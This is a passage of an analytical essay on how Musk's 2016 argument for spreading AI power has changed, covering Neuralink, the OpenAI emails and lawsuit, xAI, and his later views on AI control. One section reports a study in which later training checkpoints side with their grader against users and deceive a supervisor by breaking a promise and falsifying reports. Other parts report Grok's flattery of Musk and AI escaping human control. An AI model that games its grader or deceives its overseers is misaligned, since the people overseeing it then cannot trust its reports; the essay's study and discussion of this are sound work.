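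The implant sends its signals by Bluetooth, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. An attacker who took over the receiving computer could in principle read those signals or issue false commands. With today's device, such an attack would mostly threaten what the user does on a computer. An implant that also sent signals into the brain, as a full merger would require, would put much more at risk. Musk warned that a dictator could steal a uniquely powerful AI, and a system that sends updates to millions of brains would be at least as tempting a target.

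Access is an even larger problem, because Musk said that a small group with such powers would become dictators. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore implants for healthy people who want enhancement, but only after it has shown consistent safety in patients. Shaun Patel, a neurosurgery researcher who likes the idea of enhancement, told MIT Technology Review that a medical use had to come first and warned of "many problems" in science and technology.

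Neuralink told investors to expect 38 recipients by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, but it had only 19 at the end of 2025. The research firm Sacra estimates the total cost at about $40,000 a person, so a billion implants would cost about $40 trillion. Even at half a million implants a year, reaching a billion people would take 2,000 years. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN, told The Debrief that "high-volume" production realistically means hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands and perhaps eventually tens of thousands.

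Musk's answer is to have a robot perform the operation, as in laser eye surgery, because "we want the future to be determined by a large number of humans". This could greatly reduce costs. But some people would still get the implant years before others, and he feared that a small group would take over during those years.

The implant may also be less voluntary than Musk's promise of it to "anyone who wants it" suggests. If he is right that people without one would be in the position of a house cat, few people would call the choice free.

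### The agents people have now

For now, an AI can be tied to a person's will only through software. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

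These products resemble the AI Musk described to Levy in 2015, which works as an extension of the person who uses it. Yet OpenAI and Meta run them and can change the models or their rules, so millions of users depend on two companies' decisions. OpenAI also trains its models to rank the company's policies above a user's requests, so the agent extends the user's will only as far as the company allows. These limits are sensible when a user asks for help with a crime, and they may restrain Dr. Evil better than other people's agents would. Someone who runs an open model can escape the company's rules, but the model will still behave in ways it learned in training.

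OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, studied those habits in an experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether training teaches a model to do what people want or to score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. The two are hard to tell apart because a good grader rewards what people want. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, since a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it expects to score well.

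So the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so if both copies use the style the grader prefers, they must be giving its preferences more weight than the users'. The researchers measured how often the model used a style when the grader favoured it and the other party didn't, then subtracted the rate when those preferences were swapped. A positive result means that the model favours the grader's preferences. For the coding styles, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher.

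They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that didn't include safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader, which suggests that training made the model more responsive to its grader in particular rather than to authority in general. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

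Another test of honesty had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its work. When a late version had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one case the late version recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and decided to deceive the supervisor. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

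These were research versions, and the experiment doesn't establish how Dots or any other finished product behaves. It matters to Musk's argument because an agent can serve its user faithfully for the wrong reason. If it helps because helping scores well, nobody knows what it will do when its work isn't being graded or when the grader has made a mistake. A brain implant wouldn't solve this problem, since the AI it connects to would have the same kind of training.

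Højmark and colleagues also came close to building what Musk wanted. To check their method, they trained one version of an open OpenAI model to please the grader, another to please the company's leadership and a third to please users. The method identified the first two correctly on all four sets of tasks, but the third version still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four. The researchers attribute this to weak training rather than to their measurement. The lean shrank as they added more varied examples, so better training might remove it. But the original model already favoured the grader, and pleasing users was the hardest of the three aims to instil.

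## The organisation meant to spread AI, and Musk's later views

Whoever runs an AI agent can limit what it does for its user, and the founders of OpenAI wanted to keep that power from being concentrated in one place. They made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would have no shareholders who gain from keeping AI scarce. Its researchers would publish their work, and OpenAI would share any patents, so that other people could also build AI.

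The plan to spread AI had an exception even before OpenAI launched. In November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws under which OpenAI would need its board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a post from the company's legal fight with Musk, includes his email. Altman wanted a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders, so five people would have decided whether everyone else could have such technology. Such control is hard to avoid if some AI really is too dangerous to release, but it doesn't quite put AI in everyone's hands.

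### Sharing the fruits but not the science

Sutskever proposed a much bigger exception in a January 2016 email, which Willison (2024) quotes on his blog. He argued that if a hard takeoff happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything in the short and possibly the medium term, to help recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup" in the correspondence that OpenAI released in March 2024.

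Sharing the benefits of AI is different from sharing AI itself. A cheap medicine discovered by an AI helps the people who receive it, but they can't use it to restrain a dictator. Musk's argument depends on people having AI themselves. One word is weak evidence of what he thought, and he may have agreed only that the danger was real. Still, he didn't object, and five months later he told the Code Conference that AI power should be spread broadly.

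### The price of staying in the race

Money was a bigger obstacle than secrecy. In June 2017, Sutskever explained that a large cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not much bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run one experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10- to 100-fold as a result.

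A month later Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", if possible through exclusive access to a new chip. OpenAI was now planning to get far ahead, though it was meant to stop anyone from doing that. A laboratory that falls behind has little to share, but publishing OpenAI's papers would not give others access to the chips.

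Musk had his own doubts about openness by then. On 21 July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He called this "maybe another reason to change course". In 2016 the danger of theft had been one of his reasons for spreading AI, but now it made him doubt the existing plan.

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "we don't encourage paper writing", although he expected OpenAI's researchers to have the field's best record of accepted papers. OpenAI added a profit-making arm that capped investors' returns in March 2019. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. In August 2025 it again released models with open weights, two of them, both less capable than its best.

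### Who would control OpenAI

OpenAI says that it and Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 that the next step was a for-profit company, and that he then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. In September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

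In his own emails, Musk made a more limited demand. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The first investors, mainly Musk, would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 members, or more likely 16, leaving him with a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum. He added that if everyone else they had invited on to the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

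Under these terms, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four directors would have been a majority of the first seven, and his control would have shrunk only if they let the board grow. He may well have meant to let it grow, but the others would have had to trust him to do so.

Sutskever and Brockman decided not to. On 20 September they told Musk that the structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They were applying Musk's own argument about concentrated power to him. They didn't fully trust Altman either, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

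Musk answered nine minutes later. He said they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he wouldn't fund it until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and OpenAI says he proposed merging it into Tesla. He resigned as co-chair in February. That December he told his former colleagues to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

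### The lawsuit

In a complaint filed in California in February 2024, Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had agreed with him to found a nonprofit that would develop AGI for humanity's benefit and keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. He alleged that they had instead turned it into a closed business that served Microsoft. He withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

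The 2017 emails weaken this account but don't refute it completely. They show that Musk was willing to give up the nonprofit form, but he could have considered a for-profit company that he would help govern without agreeing to one that others built after he left. When the talks failed, he also named the nonprofit as one of two acceptable outcomes. And OpenAI, which was his opponent when it published the emails, chose which ones to release.

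A jury rejected the suit, in which Musk sought $150 billion (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 19 May 2026). The following month, a judge dismissed a separate suit by Musk's AI company, xAI, finding that it had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The xAI suit is hard to reconcile with Musk's early hopes for OpenAI, since xAI was suing over secrets it was not trying to give away.

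### Grok and the case for one more laboratory

Musk started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 and later merged it into SpaceX. The company published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, a little over four months after launching the model, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. It published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, a year after launch, when it was already selling Grok 4. Grok 2's licence forbids people to use the model to train other general-purpose AI. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters, which take up 314 gigabytes even at one byte each, so few people could run it at home.

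The strongest argument that xAI spreads power begins with a comparison to 2015, when, by Musk's account, Google had a near-monopoly. By July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within a month. If one of them turned its AI against everyone else, the other three could respond. Musk also told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he had supplied Anthropic, a competitor, with computing power it urgently needed. Old weights are still useful too, because an owner can run them without anyone's permission.

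But four laboratories are not "everyone", and Musk alone controls xAI. He told Isaacson that he needs enough votes in his companies to protect long-term projects, including AI, from impatient investors. That is a sensible way to build rockets, but his co-founders at OpenAI refused him this kind of control in 2017. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI put his Colossus 2 first among data centers operating in September.

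On the podcast Cheeky Pint in February 2026, Musk predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI into space every year than the total then running on Earth. One of his interviewers, Dwarkesh Patel, put the world's existing computing capacity at 20 to 25 gigawatts, and Musk expected to add a few hundred gigawatts a year. SpaceX might rent out much of this capacity, but it would own the machines. If he is even roughly right, one company would hold far more AI than all the others together, which is the outcome he founded OpenAI to prevent. So far xAI has joined the small group of companies that hold large amounts of AI, which gives some protection against a monopoly but does little for the ordinary owner Musk had in mind in 2016.

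### Values in place of control

Musk no longer expects people to control the most powerful AI. He told Patel that if there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be "foolish" to assume that people could keep control of it. In July he gave a similar answer to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, in an interview transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said human control in ten years was "unlikely", just as chimpanzees would be unlikely to control people. According to the transcription service Cockatoo, he added that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control such an AI himself.

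Musk now relies on the AI's own values to protect people. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argues that human survival follows from that mission. He says an AI can't understand the universe if it is deluded, so it has to seek the truth. It also has to be curious, and he thinks a curious AI would want to see what becomes of humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks. Killing them would free up material for only a few more robots and destroy a great deal of information.

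Patel objected to nearly every step. He argued that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did excellent physics, so an AI could study nature rigorously and still have terrible aims. Musk replied that those scientists couldn't escape the systems they were in. Patel also doubted that people are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms, and he warned that a model can learn during training to fool whoever grades its work. Musk said that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about the rocket and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk conceded that it mattered to look inside an AI's "mind", and said xAI was building tools to trace where its thinking goes wrong.

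Patel had the stronger argument. Curiosity is a reason to keep something around, but not to treat it well. A biologist may be fascinated by mice and still experiment on them. Musk's own comparison is with chimpanzees, for which people have set aside reserves, but the chimpanzees had no say in the boundaries. Musk didn't overstate his case, though. He said these were "only probabilities" and that trying to give an AI such values was better than not trying.

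Musk made the same case on Isaacson's podcast, *The Builders*. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) announced the podcast for 20 October. Two Chinese sites, 钛媒体 (TMTPost) and 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), published edited translations under the title *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"). In both, Musk uses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate the danger of making an AI lie. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to hide its nature from them, so it decides to deliver them dead. But HAL knows the truth. Its orders conflict, and it cares more about them than about the crew, so the story illustrates the control problem better than the value of truth.

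In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) reasonably asks why it matters who builds an AI that nobody can control. The Information had reported that Musk told employees uncontrollable AI was inevitable and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. One coherent answer is that whoever trains the AI might shape values that last after control has gone, much as parents influence an adult child. But one company would then choose values that everybody else has to live with. Landymore, a hostile critic, also notes that Grok has called itself an incarnation of Hitler and praised Musk to a suspicious degree. Both are bad signs for an AI whose main virtue is meant to be truthfulness.

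### Rival laboratories as the check

Musk still wants AI developers to restrain one another, but he now expects a few leading companies to do this. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the plan Musk gave The Economist. The companies would talk every few weeks and give their rivals a week or two with each new model before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had flagged. At Asilomar in 2017, Musk wanted government regulation, but he now doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to judge a release.

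Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to overlook each other's if they all want to release quickly. A check before release also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were still in testing at OpenAI, where no rival would have seen them. Existing cooperation is also some way short of the plan. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information about threats but don't share unreleased models, and xAI isn't a member.

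The scheme also depends on people who dislike each other. In July Musk said of Altman that "if we have to talk, we'll talk". By October, according to TMTPost, he was planning to raise the idea with Anthropic but thought relations with Altman were too bad for them to talk.

### How much of the 2016 argument he has kept

| Step in the 2016 argument | Musk's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody will stop AI from becoming far more powerful | Kept, and he doubts that people should stop it if they could |
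| A small group that alone holds the strongest AI can dominate everyone | Weakened, because he expects AI to escape its owners' control |
| Somebody worse can steal a well-meaning owner's AI | Weakened for the same reason, since a thief couldn't control it either |
| Many people with AI can together overcome one wrongdoer | Replaced by a few companies that test one another's models |
| Merging with AI solves the control problem | Replaced by AI that values truth and is curious |
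| He knows of no better arrangement | Kept, but about a different arrangement |

Most of these changes follow from Musk's expectation that people will lose control of AI. He told Isaacson that in the end even the rich won't control AI, because it will control itself. In 2016 he feared a dictator with an obedient AI, but if the AI doesn't obey, it is a much greater worry than the dictator. This applies only to the far future he expects. Until AI outgrows its owners, they can still use it against other people, and his newer argument does little to address that danger.

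The brain link is no longer central to Musk's reasoning. When Patel asked how people should relate to a vastly larger population of AIs, Musk talked about the AIs' values and didn't mention Neuralink. He still wants people in charge, and he told Isaacson that, emotionally, he would like humans always to keep control. He also admits that his first remedy, OpenAI, backfired. He told Minton Beddoes that OpenAI and then Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had sped AI up, "which wasn't really my intention".

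Musk partly returned to the original idea in an interview for Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026. In the translation by 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), he suggests that AI could aim to maximise the overall freedom of action of all human beings. This is the nearest he came in these interviews to the "individual human wills" of OpenAI's founding statement. But in the 2015 idea each person's AI would have followed that person's wishes, whereas here an AI would work out how to maximise total freedom, which can rise while some people's freedom shrinks.
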